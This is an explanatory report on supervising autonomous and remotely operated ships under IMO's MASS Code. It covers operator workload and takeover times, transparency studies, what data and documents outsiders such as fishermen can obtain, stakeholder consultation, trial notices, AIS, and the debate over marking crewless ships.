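The MASS Code has some provisions for when several ships need attention at once. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should be treated as an alarm, and an operator should be able to delegate a ship's alerts to another console. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until it is over, so somebody else has to look after their other ships. These arrangements depend on a colleague being free, and in a storm the colleagues' ships may be in trouble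 too. A centre therefore needs enough staff to cope when many ships are in trouble at once, or ships that can wait safely on their own until an operator is free.

Companies have been more cautious than MUNIN's figure suggests. At Massterly, one technician ashore supervises the machinery of three ships, and at Ocean Infinity a small team supervises several crewless vessels. Neither case shows that one navigator can safely look after six cargo ships.

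*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of how the number of ships affects supervision. The NTNU study grew out of the Shore Control Lab, a full-scale prototype control centre that Veitch presents in his thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023). The 32 participants, some navigators and some video gamers, supervised either one or three simulated vessels. Each participant then dealt with two critical events. In the first, the software detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take control.

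The researchers also varied how long participants had been watching (5 or 30 minutes), how long they had to act (20 or 60 seconds) and whether they had a decision support system. Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, with less time to act, and without the support system.

This is decent evidence that extra ships reduce performance well before an operator reaches six. It is not enough for a company to decide where to set the limit, because the study did not test two ships or six. The study also had few participants for the number of factors it varied. If the groups were equal, each comparison was between two groups of 16 people, which is too few to show reliably whether, for instance, a good support system makes up for the burden of two extra ships.

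In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people acted as shore operators for simulated unmanned cargo vessels, using a prototype that the researchers built on a complete ship's bridge system. The researchers concluded that problems of human perception could remain even in a system made of individually reliable parts.

### How long a takeover takes

If two ships three nautical miles apart approach each other head-on at 12 knots each, they close at 24 knots and meet in 7.5 minutes. The operator has to turn well before then. If she wants to begin the turn while the ships are still one nautical mile apart, she has five minutes. If she has just started a ten-minute job on another ship and finishes it first, the two ships will have met two and a half minutes before she is free.

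Estimates of how long an operator needs to take over differ widely. According to *Foundation models on the bridge*, the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova et al., 2024) suggest that a takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. Porathe thinks an operator who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes than seconds.

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), studied takeover time by looking at what happens on ordinary ships when a junior officer calls the captain to the bridge. The captain has not been following the situation, like an operator who has been busy elsewhere. The researchers surveyed 47 master mariners, who estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand what was going on. Nine estimated five minutes, and the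 longest estimate was ten. More experienced captains did not report being faster.

In the most stressful call they could remember, the captains had about 8.1 minutes to avert the danger and used 3.1 of them to get ready. In the example of the two ships above, an operator who needed three minutes to prepare would have two minutes left to decide and act before the ships were a mile apart, and one who needed five minutes would have none.

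These figures come from memory, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator doesn't make. But a captain who arrives on the bridge finds an officer who can explain the problem. For the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective and 11 rated them as ineffective. When nobody is on board, the operator must at first work out the problem from the alarms and displays alone, so she could easily lose some of the time she saves by not walking.

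The time limits in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues were much shorter. Two ships closing at 24 knots come about 250 metres nearer in 20 seconds and 740 metres in a minute. Such limits suit a small ferry in a harbour, or a cargo ship whose software alerts the operator far too late.

Whether an operator has "ample time" therefore depends mostly on how early the software calls her. Calling earlier also means calling more often, because some calls will concern problems that would have resolved themselves. If earlier warnings doubled the number of calls in the six-ship example, the chance of a clash would rise from 16% to about 29%. A company that promises its flag State both early warnings and many ships per operator should have to show that it has done this calculation.

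### Boredom and fading skills

An operator who has to attend to her ships for 12 minutes an hour must stay alert for the other 48. Under the MASS Code, companies should design watchkeeping duties to "maintain operational attentiveness", but the Code doesn't explain how. In the NTNU experiment, the length of the monitoring period affected how bored people were but had only a minor effect on their performance. That is mildly reassuring, although the longest period was only 30 minutes.

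In the same experiment, neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. The gamers' speed with screens and the navigators' knowledge of the sea may have cancelled out, or the simulated events may have been too short and simple to need much seamanship. The result neither supports nor refutes the Code's rule that remote operators should be at least as qualified as seafarers, because the rule is meant for rarer and messier situations than a laboratory can easily stage.

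Skill loss is harder to study because it takes years. The argument for worrying about it goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Automation takes over the easy work and leaves people the hard cases, so they get less practice but need more skill when they have to step in. Porathe asks how long an experienced deck officer would take to forget how a big ship behaves in heavy seas. Nobody has yet followed remote operators long enough to find out.

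The MASS Code could make this worse. Seafarers have to renew their certificates periodically, normally by showing recent service at sea, but the Code lets a flag State accept experience in a remote centre instead. This is fair to people whose jobs have moved ashore, but someone could keep a valid certificate for years while hardly ever handling a ship. The Code also extends drills to remote operators, and these would be a good opportunity to check whether they can still handle a ship.

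### Whether explanations help

Software that shows its reasoning might shorten a takeover. Researchers call this automation transparency, meaning how far a system shows people what it perceives, what it intends and why. (Transparency towards other ships raises different problems, since their crews cannot see the operator's screens.)

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues designed a radar display with three layers of explanation. The basic layer shows the software's decision to give way, the ship's planned track in six-minute steps and the next action, such as a 12-degree turn to starboard. The second adds the analysis behind the decision, marking the vessel on a collision course in red and another relevant vessel in orange, and showing where the ship has room to manoeuvre. The third adds the input data, including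 the software's classification of every vessel and the state of the sensors.

The researchers started with the decision because a supervisor first needs to know whether the software can avoid the collision. They expected showing everything at once to overload her.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024) tested how transparency affected 34 navigators' understanding of a collision-avoidance system. They interpreted what the system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved their situational awareness without adding to their mental workload. In complex traffic, it also made up for the difficulty of understanding the system's reasoning. But when the display included that reasoning, the navigators took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned to do. The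 researchers therefore advised caution in using such displays when time is short.

The feared overload slowed people down but did not show up as mental effort. An operator with five minutes probably has time for some extra reading, but one with 20 seconds does not. The experiment also measured how well people understood the software, which is only part of the job. A supervisor also has to decide whether the software is right and act if it is wrong.

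Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, built "transparency layers" out of labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next. They tested the layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators, and measured awareness with a standard technique, asking participants about the situation during the exercise. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project the future, the third level of situational awareness. The layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decisions, which may be a side effect.

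A preference for looking ahead makes sense, because a picture of where both ships will be in six minutes shows the operator what they most urgently need to know. The passivity is concerning, because a display that makes the software's plan look clear and complete may also make people less inclined to question it.

Evidence from outside shipping is mixed too. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on automation in plant operations. In the first two, transparency helped people supervise automation that controlled individual components. In the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, there was no such benefit. Collision-avoidance software is more like the automation in the third experiment, since it assesses a situation and carries out a sequence of actions. The results from the 34 navigators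 suggest that transparency does help, and they deserve more weight because they come from shipping, but they do not settle what happens when people have to intervene.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of seafarers' views on AI decision support, conducted from December 2025 to April 2026. About half of the 66 complete responses came from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of two traffic situations, one clear and one crowded, and said what they would do. They then saw the same images with advice from a "maritime assistant", which showed how much speed and rudder had contributed to its decision.

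Most found the advice easy to understand, rating it 4.1 out of 5 on average in the first situation. Their overall trust was cautious and did not differ measurably between the clear and crowded situations. Few reported changing what they intended to do, and the median response to that statement was 2 out of 5, meaning mild disagreement. In open comments, some thought the assistant would save time or give young officers confidence. Others worried about faulty sensors and false satellite signals, or predicted that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic.

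Few respondents changed their minds, but they had little reason to, because the assistant's advice was always correct and their own answers mostly matched the expected ones. Their consistency is therefore weak evidence of healthy independence, and the survey could not show whether they would have spotted bad advice. They also answered as officers on a bridge, with one ship and no time pressure.

Together, these studies support a display that first shows the software's decision and its prediction of what will happen next, with the reasoning one click away. In the harbour trial of the Prometheus workstation, participants who found the AI's text too long wanted something similar. A better test would have experienced operators supervise several ships with software that is occasionally wrong, and count how often they catch the error in time.

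### What supervision from shore means on the water

A company can truthfully tell a harbour authority or a fishing association that people ashore monitor its ship around the clock. This means that data reaches a room with a qualified person in it. That person may be watching another ship or misreading the right screen. A fisherman in the same fjord cannot tell these cases apart, because the ship sits still in all of them.

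The centre's records would not fully show whether the operator had understood the situation either. A log might show that an alert appeared at 14:02 and that she acknowledged it five seconds later, but the engineers on *Viking Sky* also acknowledged their alarms. Better evidence would be an action that required her to understand the situation, such as marking the fishing gear on her chart or delaying the restart until the boat had passed. Until he has such evidence, the fisherman is safer assuming that nobody ashore has noticed him.

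## Deciding what outsiders may see

The fisherman in the fjord has to guess what the ship will do because its data go only to the operations centre. Companies have several reasons for restricting the data, some much better than others. Other records could help him too. Before the ship sailed, somebody had to write down when it would stop, what it would do next and who would supervise it, but very few people get to read those documents.

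### Why the data stop at the centre

According to Allan, in *MASS*, the Norwegian survey vessel *Reach Remote 1*, which sails with nobody aboard, operates within an enclosed network with strict access rights. End-to-end encryption covers all communication between the vessel and the centre, so someone who intercepts the signal can't read it.

Several organisations see some of the operations centre's work. According to Kongsberg's *Reach Remote 1 Named ‘Ship of the Year 2024’ at SMM*, Massterly controls the vessel from Horten, while the survey company Reach Subsea deals with clients and runs the underwater vehicles from a centre in Haugesund. World Oil's *Kongsberg delivers first REACH REMOTE USV to revolutionize uncrewed offshore operations* (2025) reports that the classification society DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversaw the sea trials. Each of these organisations has access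 through a contract or an official role, neither of which the crew of a passing fishing boat has.

The simplest reason for keeping data in the centre is that engineers built the link to connect a ship with a centre. A ship that can send only a few million bits a second can't send video to everyone in sight, but that doesn't explain why the fisherman gets no information at all. Once data have reached the shore, the centre can copy them without using any more of the ship's capacity. A short text saying that the ship has stopped and is holding position might take up 200 bytes. Sending it every ten seconds would use 160 bits a second, which is one 25,000th of a video stream of 4 megabits a second.

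Protection against attack is a better reason to keep data from outsiders. Anyone who could send commands into the ship's network might be able to steer it, so IMO's MASS Code calls for protecting data in transit and checking their source. Checking the source doesn't require secrecy, because a digital signature lets the ship reject a false command even if anyone can read the genuine ones. Encryption hides the contents, which matters for passwords, software versions and the hours when one operator has several ships to watch. It matters much less for the news that a ship has stopped, which anyone nearby can see.

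A company can also publish information without opening its control network. A one-way gateway, a device that can pass data only outwards, could copy a few selected items to a public server. It would cost money, and engineers can make mistakes with every connection they add. Ville Vihervaara of Kongsberg Maritime told Allan that firewalls must keep intruders out without adding too much delay. Delay matters on the control link, but a public message could go out a few seconds late without slowing any command.

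The international code on ship and port security (ISPS), which applies to autonomous ships and their centres, requires companies to keep a ship's security plan from people without authorisation. Under the MASS Code, the ship should be able to exchange security-related information on request with governments, port authorities and port facilities, depending on how sensitive it is and who has clearance, but this list does not include skippers or residents. Under the same chapter, when a security incident affects the ship, its systems should provide enough information to keep outside responders and other ships safe. The security rules therefore justify withholding the plan, but not the ship's status.

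Data from autonomous ships are also worth money because developers use them to train and test software. In May 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed letters of intent to join a Korean government data platform by sharing data, designating ships for data collection or providing equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches Autonomous Ship AI Data Platform*. The research institute that runs the project plans to collect about 100 types of data. Companies will evidently share valuable data when they expect something in return, but a fisherman has nothing to offer them in exchange.

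A rival could learn a lot from months of sensor recordings and almost nothing from a message that a ship has stopped. It is harder to decide whether outsiders should see failure statistics, because competitors could use them in a sales pitch, but people who use the same waters have the strongest interest in seeing them. Tony Boylen, a specialist at the classification society Lloyd's Register, argued in Allan's article that companies can earn trust by sharing performance data, disclosing incidents and explaining what they learned.

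Privacy is a good reason not to stream video to the public, because a camera that can find a swimmer's head at night can also film people on their boats and in their gardens. The European Commission's *EU Operational Guidelines for Trials of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2020) mention the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a ground on which authorities may restrict a trial. The privacy objection hardly applies to status messages, which contain no pictures of anyone. The GDPR also gives people a right to ask for footage in which they are identifiable, so a resident filmed in her garden may have a stronger claim to that footage than to an explanation of why the ship stopped nearby.

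Lawyers may also advise silence because the law on liability is unsettled. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Remote controlled and autonomous shipping* describes unanswered questions about the civil and criminal liability of people in remote control centres. Until courts or legislators answer them, a company can't be sure what it risks by publishing information. If a centre announces that its ship will hold position for ten minutes and the ship moves after five, a fisherman who relied on the message has a stronger complaint than one who guessed what the ship would do. The company could reduce that risk by stating only what the ship is doing now. Silence also protects the company less than it might hope, because the authorities can still ask for its recorded data.

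Caution about blame can restrict information even within the industry. For *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* (2022), Asplund and Ulfvengren interviewed operators from two Swedish transport agencies about emergencies on autonomous ships. They concluded that engineering firms need better informal ways to gather and share information, and that development and operations should work more closely together to avoid "a too cautious approach to accountability".

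Even a company willing to share all its data would struggle to find outsiders who could use it. A fisherman handling his gear has a radio and a phone, and a traffic officer with thirty ships on the screen can't also watch their cameras. There is no common format either. According to *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* by IACS, the association of classification societies, IACS is writing a recommendation on communications and connectivity for these ships but is still investigating whether it needs any on remote centres or the concept of operations. Companies may also define a fallback state differently, for example as dropping anchor or as holding position with the thrusters. This is a strong argument for sending outsiders a few standard messages instead of raw data.

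Engineers have to limit what data leaves the ship and keep strangers away from the controls, and the law protects security plans and images of people, but withholding a short status message is a choice. What outsiders can see also depends on who owns the centre. Asplund and Ulfvengren point out that future operators might work for private shipping companies or for public traffic services. If a traffic service ran the centre, its officers could walk across the room to see the ship's data.

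### What the company files and who reads it

To get a ship approved under the MASS Code, a company (the "submitter") gives the flag State a set of documents. The flag State, or an organisation it recognises, then issues one certificate for the ship and another for the centre.

| Document | What it contains | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | The ship, its functions and the role of people, including how they will deal with third parties | Flag State; a description goes into the ship's record |
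| Operational envelope | The area, weather, traffic and connectivity in which the ship can operate safely | Flag State; the limits go into the ship's record |
| Risk assessment | Hazards and the measures against them | Flag State |
| Task allocation summary | Which tasks people do and which the software does, in normal, abnormal and emergency situations | Flag State; a copy accompanies the ship's record |
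| Regulatory gap analysis | The rules from which the ship deviates, and why the alternative is acceptable | Flag State; authorised deviations go into the ship's record |
| Ship certificate and record | Proof of inspection, the details above and a list of approved centres | The ship, with a copy at the centre |
| Centre certificate and record | Restrictions on the centre and the quality of its link | The centre, which needs one for each ship |

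The Code does not explicitly give ports, traffic services, skippers or residents a right to any of these documents, though two provisions come close. Any conditions that the flag State attaches to the ship's operation should reach "relevant parties", a term the Code does not define. The centre should also have facilities for sharing certificates and other documents that demonstrate compliance. The Code does not specify with whom, but inspectors are the obvious recipients.

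National freedom-of-information laws may help. In countries that have them, such as Norway, anyone can ask the maritime authority for documents it holds, although the authority can usually withhold trade secrets and security details. A resident who can wait a few weeks might get something useful this way, but that is too slow for a skipper who wants to know why a ship has just stopped.

The answer to the fisherman's question was probably in the ship's record, two hundred metres away from him in a folder or on a computer on board. The standard form for that record has a table of fallback states, with one column for the conditions that trigger each state and another for the ship's response. In the fjord example, the table might show that the ship stops and holds position if a sensor fails, and resumes its voyage when the sensor recovers. If the fisherman had read that, he would have known not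 to cross ahead of the ship.

One reasonable objection to publishing the whole table is that people who know exactly what makes a ship stop could stop it on purpose, for a protest or a robbery. This applies mainly to the column of triggers, so a company could publish the responses on a single page and keep the triggers private.

The risk assessment has the fewest guaranteed readers. The flag State should see a rough version at the start, a full one before approving the preliminary design, and an updated one for final approval and after later changes. The assessment is not part of either certificate's record, so it need not be kept on the ship or in the centre. Remote operators should know the type and purpose of the documents for their work, but the Code does not provide for them to read the assessment. An operator might therefore not know which dangers her company considered and accepted.

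### Who counts as a stakeholder

Outsiders could still influence the approval if they were consulted. Paragraph 6.1.5 of the MASS Code provides for early discussions after "appropriate identification of relevant stakeholders by the Submitter", so the company seeking approval decides who the relevant stakeholders are.

This makes some practical sense, because the company knows the route and can find out who uses it. The flag State's officials may be in a capital hundreds of kilometres away, and for a foreign-flagged ship they may never have seen the harbour. The word "appropriate" also gives them grounds to reject a list that is obviously too short.

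But the wording favours insiders. The paragraph doesn't use the Code's own term for outsiders, "third parties". The discussions are meant to let the flag State evaluate the ship's safety, not to let stakeholders object. The resolution that adopted the Code mentions "other stakeholders" after authorities, shipbuilders, owners, operators and insurers, which suggests people with a professional role in the project. In the trial guidelines from both IMO and the European Commission, "relevant stakeholders" are explicitly shipowners, operators and others involved in conducting the trial.

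A company could therefore talk to the port, the pilots and its insurer, leave out the fishing association and the kayak club, and still comply with the paragraph. An official who doesn't know the kayak club exists won't notice that it was left out. The flag State can ask for further information at any point in the approval, so it could ask the company to name the groups that use the water and explain why it left any out, but the Code doesn't require the flag State to do so.

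### Whose risks the assessment covers

If nobody consults the fisherman, he depends on the risk assessment, but the opening paragraph of the Code's chapter on risk assessment (7.1) names only persons on board, the environment and the ship. Other clauses are wider. Under 8.4.3, a ship in a fallback state should avoid harm to human life, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Under 9.1, designers should minimise threats to the same things, but using a risk assessment "as described in chapter 7", which opens with the narrower list.

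The strongest textual argument for the fisherman is the Code's definition of hazards as situations that could threaten "human life, health, property or the environment". Under 7.8, the assessment should address hazards associated with the ship's operational envelope, and the definition isn't limited to threats to the ship itself. It even covers his fishing gear, which 8.4.3 and 9.1 don't clearly protect because a net is not a life or a ship and hardly counts as infrastructure.

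A flag State can use the Code to insist on including outsiders in the assessment, though a company that prefers to leave them out can cite 7.1. The flag State and the company should agree on the evaluation criteria for each approval, so an official could resolve the disagreement by adding people in other boats to those criteria.

The choice affects the result because it changes how serious a scenario looks. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes RBAT, a risk assessment method from the European Maritime Safety Agency that the MASS Code cites. RBAT combines the severity of the worst outcome, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the ship's exposure to the conditions that make the scenario possible. Suppose an analyst applies it to a ship that stops in a fjord and later moves off. The worst outcome is a delay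 for the two people on board, but death for a man in a small boat ahead of the bow. The analyst will look for further safeguards only if she has thought of the man in the boat.

Another method that the Code cites, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with a list of losses to prevent. If analysts leave "injury to someone in a small boat" off the list, they won't look for ways it could happen. Neurohr and colleagues observe that current approaches centre on the ship and treat remote control as one of its functions. They propose a database of hazards that companies could reuse when they certify a centre with a new ship. This would save work and might help companies find dangers that a single team would miss, but if the database left out small boats, every company that relied on it could leave them out too.

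The fisherman can't find out which reading his country's authority chose, because nobody has to show him the assessment.

### Notice and consultation during trials

People nearby have a better claim to information while a ship is on trial. Under IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* (2019), organisers should take "reasonable steps" to inform third parties whom the trial might affect. These can include people who don't interact with the ship, such as a kayaker. Organisers should also report the details to the authorities early enough for them to tell people in the area.

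Under the European Commission's guidelines, which are also voluntary, authorities should prefer areas with little or moderate traffic for early trials. They should have ways to mark the area, such as official notices to mariners, buoys and NAVTEX, a system that broadcasts written warnings to ships. The local traffic service should take part from the application to the debriefing, receive relevant data about the ship, and be able to have the trial stopped. The company's risk assessment should consider everyone in the chain and how the trial may affect them, which is a wider scope than in the opening of the MASS Code's chapter on risk.

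Few kayakers read notices to mariners or carry a NAVTEX receiver, so most will miss a warning sent through either. The guidelines also describe a European monitoring service that can alert the authorities automatically when another vessel enters a trial area. The service does not alert the people on that vessel, so they depend on an official to radio them.

These guidelines have weaker provisions for consultation than for notice. An applicant should describe other activities in the area, including seasonal ones, and name the people involved "if possible". An applicant could therefore name a fishing association that never hears about the application. Local or regional authorities "may need to be involved".

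Under the guidelines, commercial interests must not keep relevant data from the authority. The authority should also receive a final report, which may describe the occasions when a person had to step in to bring the ship back to safety. Other interested parties may see parts of the report only if the company agrees. A fisherman might therefore learn about a planned trial from a notice but need the company's permission to find out how it went.

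South Korea gives local government a larger role. In September 2026, it designated a "regulatory free zone" off Busan and Pohang for new marine leisure technology, including autonomous leisure boats. The zone covers 682 square kilometres and runs until the end of 2030. One of its four exemptions allows an autonomous navigation system to count as the vessel's operator, according to Busan Metropolitan City's *Busan and Gyeongbuk Secure First-Ever Designation for the New Marine Leisure Interregional* (2026). Local governments apply for these zones, and consultation with the ministries responsible for the rules follows (Financial News, 2026). Swimmers and sailing clubs with concerns would do best to take them to the city, since the outcome affects it directly.

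The British government consulted on the rules for autonomous ships. Its response, *Future of Transport Regulatory Review*, covers harbours, security, liability and designated test areas. Such consultation can change the law, but it happens too early to address a particular ship on a particular route.

People who sail between countries can't rely on any one of these arrangements. The *MoU on Maritime Autonomy* (2023) acknowledges, in discussing commercial plans for the North Sea, that governments' frameworks for domestic operations vary. Kevin Jones of the University of Plymouth told Allan that the rules on what companies may do are inconsistent "even within a single harbour".

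The MASS Code has no comparable provision on public notice for routine service. It allows a ship to start work on a provisional certificate that limits the area and period of testing, but doesn't call for anyone to publish those limits. Even the trial guidelines no longer apply once the tests are over.

People need to be told once, before an approved autonomous ship enters service, how it behaves when something goes wrong. It may stop in the middle of a fjord because a sensor has failed, which an ordinary ship rarely does. They don't need a warning every time it passes, because an approved ship should be as safe as any other, and under the Code it has no privileges over conventional ships. Nobody issues a warning when an ordinary cargo ship starts a new route, and people would soon ignore a permanent warning.

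### Who gets what from one ship

A hypothetical 90-metre cargo ship carries fish feed along a coast, with two people aboard and a remote centre ashore. It flies the flag of the country where it trades, and that country has chosen to apply the MASS Code and both sets of trial guidelines.

In the table, "required" means the Code, the guidelines or ordinary shipping law calls for the recipient to have the information. "Optional" means no clear rule calls for it, but an existing contact or service could supply it. "Absent" means there is no clear rule and no such contact or service. The table leaves out accident investigations and freedom-of-information requests.

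| Information | Remote operator | Flag State | Port | Traffic service | Nearby skipper | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, position, course and speed | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Live sensor picture | Required | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Who has control at the moment | Required | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
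| That the ship has entered a fallback state | Required | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| What it does in each fallback state | Required | Required | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Limits on weather, area and traffic | Required | Required | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Risk assessment | Optional | Required | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Ship and centre certificates | Required | Required | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
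| Security information | Required | Required, on request | Required, on request | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Notice of a trial | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Optional |

Some entries need a qualification. The skipper gets the ship's position by radio only if he has a receiver, while the resident can look it up on a tracking website. A ship that can't manoeuvre has to show the usual lights or shapes, and may have to report its breakdown. But a ship in a fallback state may still be able to manoeuvre, and then outsiders won't learn of the fallback through those rules. If the flag State counted the port and the traffic service among the "relevant parties", the limits on weather, area and traffic would be "required" for both.

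The flag State knows a great deal about how the ship should behave but need not know what the ship is doing at any given moment. The operator does know this, but may never have read the risk assessment. Most entries for the port and the traffic service are "optional", so the information they get depends largely on what they ask for.

A port can often make disclosure a condition of entry. It could require the company to explain the ship's fallback states to the harbour office and to publish a one-page summary for local boats. The skipper has no such leverage, so his best chance is to persuade the port to ask on his behalf, preferably before the ship's first visit.

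## Informing other vessels, traffic services and pilots

A skipper who has not read the company's documents must rely on what he can see, hear and pick up by radio when deciding whether to cross ahead of its ship. If people ashore are running the ship, almost none of this information distinguishes it from any other ship.

### What people on the water can see, hear and receive

The ship's movement is the most useful clue. If its compass bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two vessels are on course to collide. Other crews easily notice one large turn but may miss a series of small ones, so the collision regulations (COLREGs) call for course changes large enough to be obvious. At night, a red light on the left side, a green one on the right and white lights on the masts and stern show which way the ship is pointing. By day, black balls, cones and diamonds show that a vessel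 is anchored, fishing or unable to manoeuvre normally. Radar gives the ship's distance and direction and, after a few minutes of tracking, its course and speed.

Horn signals come closest to announcing a manoeuvre. When vessels are in sight of each other, one short blast means a turn to starboard (right), two mean a turn to port (left), and three mean that the engines are going astern. Five or more mean that the person sounding them doesn't understand what the other vessel is doing, or doubts that it is doing enough to avoid a collision. A fisherman can sound five blasts at an autonomous ship, but this helps only if the ship has microphones and its software or somebody ashore monitors them.

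A large ship under way uses AIS to broadcast its identity number, navigational status, position, speed, course, heading and rate of turn every few seconds. Every six minutes it sends a longer message with its name, call sign, type, dimensions, draught, destination and expected time of arrival. Somebody has to enter the destination and status by hand, so both are often out of date.

The AIS status field can hold 16 values, such as "under way using engine", "at anchor" and "not under command". None of the established values means that software is steering or that the bridge is empty. AIS also omits what the software plans to do next, who is in charge, where that person is and what the ship has detected. A receiver can show within seconds that a ship has begun to turn, but not that a turn is due in four minutes or that the software has misclassified a marker buoy as a wave.

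Many people near the ship have no AIS. IMO requires it on ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, on cargo ships of 500 and above on domestic ones, and on passenger ships of any size. The rule doesn't cover kayaks, most yachts and small fishing boats, although some governments require AIS on more vessels. A kayaker without AIS can't receive the ship's AIS signal or transmit one, so the ship has to detect him by camera, radar or sound.

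Anyone with a VHF radio, the standard short-range voice radio used at sea, can call a ship by name. An officer answers on a crewed bridge, but if nobody is aboard, the ship's equipment has to relay the call to the remote operations centre and transmit the reply.

### One crossing seen from four places

Suppose a 90-metre cargo ship with nobody aboard is heading north at 12 knots on a clear day. A small crewed tanker approaches from its starboard side, heading west at the same speed. The regulations require the cargo ship to give way and the tanker to hold its course and speed at first. A kayaker is resting about 950 metres east of the cargo ship's track. The cargo ship's software plans a 40-degree turn to starboard to pass behind the tanker.

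*The Role of VTS Operators in New Maritime Safety Situations* (Baldauf, Kitada and Froholdt, 2023) reports a simulator study of traffic officers that had the remote centre take 15 to 20 seconds to answer each radio call. One participant remarked that other vessels would use such gaps to make their own calls, as they do in the example.

The minutes in the table count down to the collision that would occur if neither ship turned.

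| Minutes left | Remote operations centre | Tanker's bridge | Traffic service | Kayak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The screen shows the tanker 3.4 nautical miles away and a turn planned in four minutes | A ship on a steady bearing, with a name, course and speed on AIS | Two tracks converge, so the traffic officer calls the cargo ship by radio | A ship that will pass well clear to the west |
| 10 | Another vessel is using the channel, so the operator telephones the traffic service | The officer heard the call but no answer | The traffic officer learns of the planned turn by telephone | No change |
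| 8 | The software begins the turn, which will leave a gap of 0.8 nautical miles | The cargo ship turns at last | The turn matches what the operator promised, and the traffic officer moves on to other ships | The ship swings round and points at the kayak from 1,500 metres away |
| 6 | The software detects a small object 740 metres ahead and turns 10 degrees to port to pass north-west of it | The cargo ship is going clear | No kayak on the display | The kayaker paddles north-west, towards the water that the ship seemed to be leaving |
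| 5 | The operator sees the kayak moving into the ship's new path, takes control and turns back to starboard | A small change of course that hardly matters | Nothing that needs attention | The ship has turned twice more, for no reason that the kayaker can see |
| 4 | The ship passes about 120 metres behind the kayak | The gap is growing as planned | Two ships passing safely | A near miss |

The four people understand the situation most differently with eight minutes left. The operator expected the turn. The tanker's officer is relieved, and the traffic officer thinks the problem is over. The kayaker sees the ship, which was going to miss him, turn towards him.

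If the paddler had stayed where he was, the software's 10-degree turn would have taken the ship past him about 130 metres away. Instead he tried to escape, and in two minutes at 3 knots he covered 185 metres, which took him across the ship's new path. His guess was reasonable, since he didn't know whether the ship had detected him or how long it would hold its course.

The tanker's officer spends four uneasy minutes waiting for a turn. The centre already knows the turn is coming, and the traffic service learns of it during the wait. The officer would have heard the answer on an open radio channel, but he could not hear the telephone call.

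Much of this could happen with an ordinary ship, whose officer might also turn for the tanker and frighten the kayaker. But an officer on the bridge could answer the radio at once, and the tanker's crew could hear the answer. The kayaker might also see somebody looking at him through binoculars, which would give him some weak evidence of what the ship will do.

### The dispute over marking

Porathe argued in *Interaction Between Manned and Autonomous Ships* (2019) that a ship in "self-drive" mode should signal this to others rather than "remain anonymous, just as any other ship". He also wanted its automation to be transparent, so that people on nearby vessels could see whether the ship had detected them and what it was going to do.

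One reason to signal that software is steering a ship is that it may not manoeuvre as people expect. *Your friendly and communicative MASS* (2021), a concept paper from NTNU, points out that artificial intelligence may be able to handle very complex situations and look further ahead than a person can. It might therefore turn early to avoid a conflict that nobody else has noticed. The manoeuvre could be safe but still puzzle the crew of a fishing boat, who might react badly. If they knew that software was steering, they might at least allow for this.

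The case for anonymity rests partly on the regulations, which give some vessels priority over others because of what they are doing or can't do, such as fishing or being unable to steer. Whether a person or a computer is steering makes no difference. If an autonomous ship obeys the same rules, other skippers have the same duties with or without a label. A label might also encourage bad behaviour. A ferry captain who knows that the software always turns away in good time could hold his course to save two minutes when he ought to give way.

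However, a ship on a fixed route is hardly anonymous. *Marit* crosses the same fjord repeatedly, and the local ferry captains know its name and will soon learn its habits. Strangers learn the most from a label, and they have had the least opportunity to learn how to exploit the ship. Fear of exploitation is therefore a better argument against running predictable software on a regular route, even on an unmarked ship, than against putting an identifying light on the mast.

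A more serious weakness of labels is that "autonomous" means too many things. If a ship whose engineer works ashore displays the same label as one with an empty bridge, a skipper who meets the first ship may wrongly conclude that nobody on board is keeping a lookout.

Seafarers seem to favour marking autonomous ships. Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, surveyed people in the industry between January and March 2021. Of 562 participants, 271 completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 223 who were licensed deck officers, including pilots. The officers compared the existing regulations with amended versions and chose which would better preserve safety among ships with nobody aboard. The researchers concluded that autonomous ships should be identifiable and that a few terms and definitions in the regulations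 needed small amendments.

The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and personal contacts, and fewer than half finished the 50 questions, so the result may not represent deck officers in general. The result also concerns opinions. Officers may want to know which ships are autonomous, but knowing may not help them handle an encounter any better.

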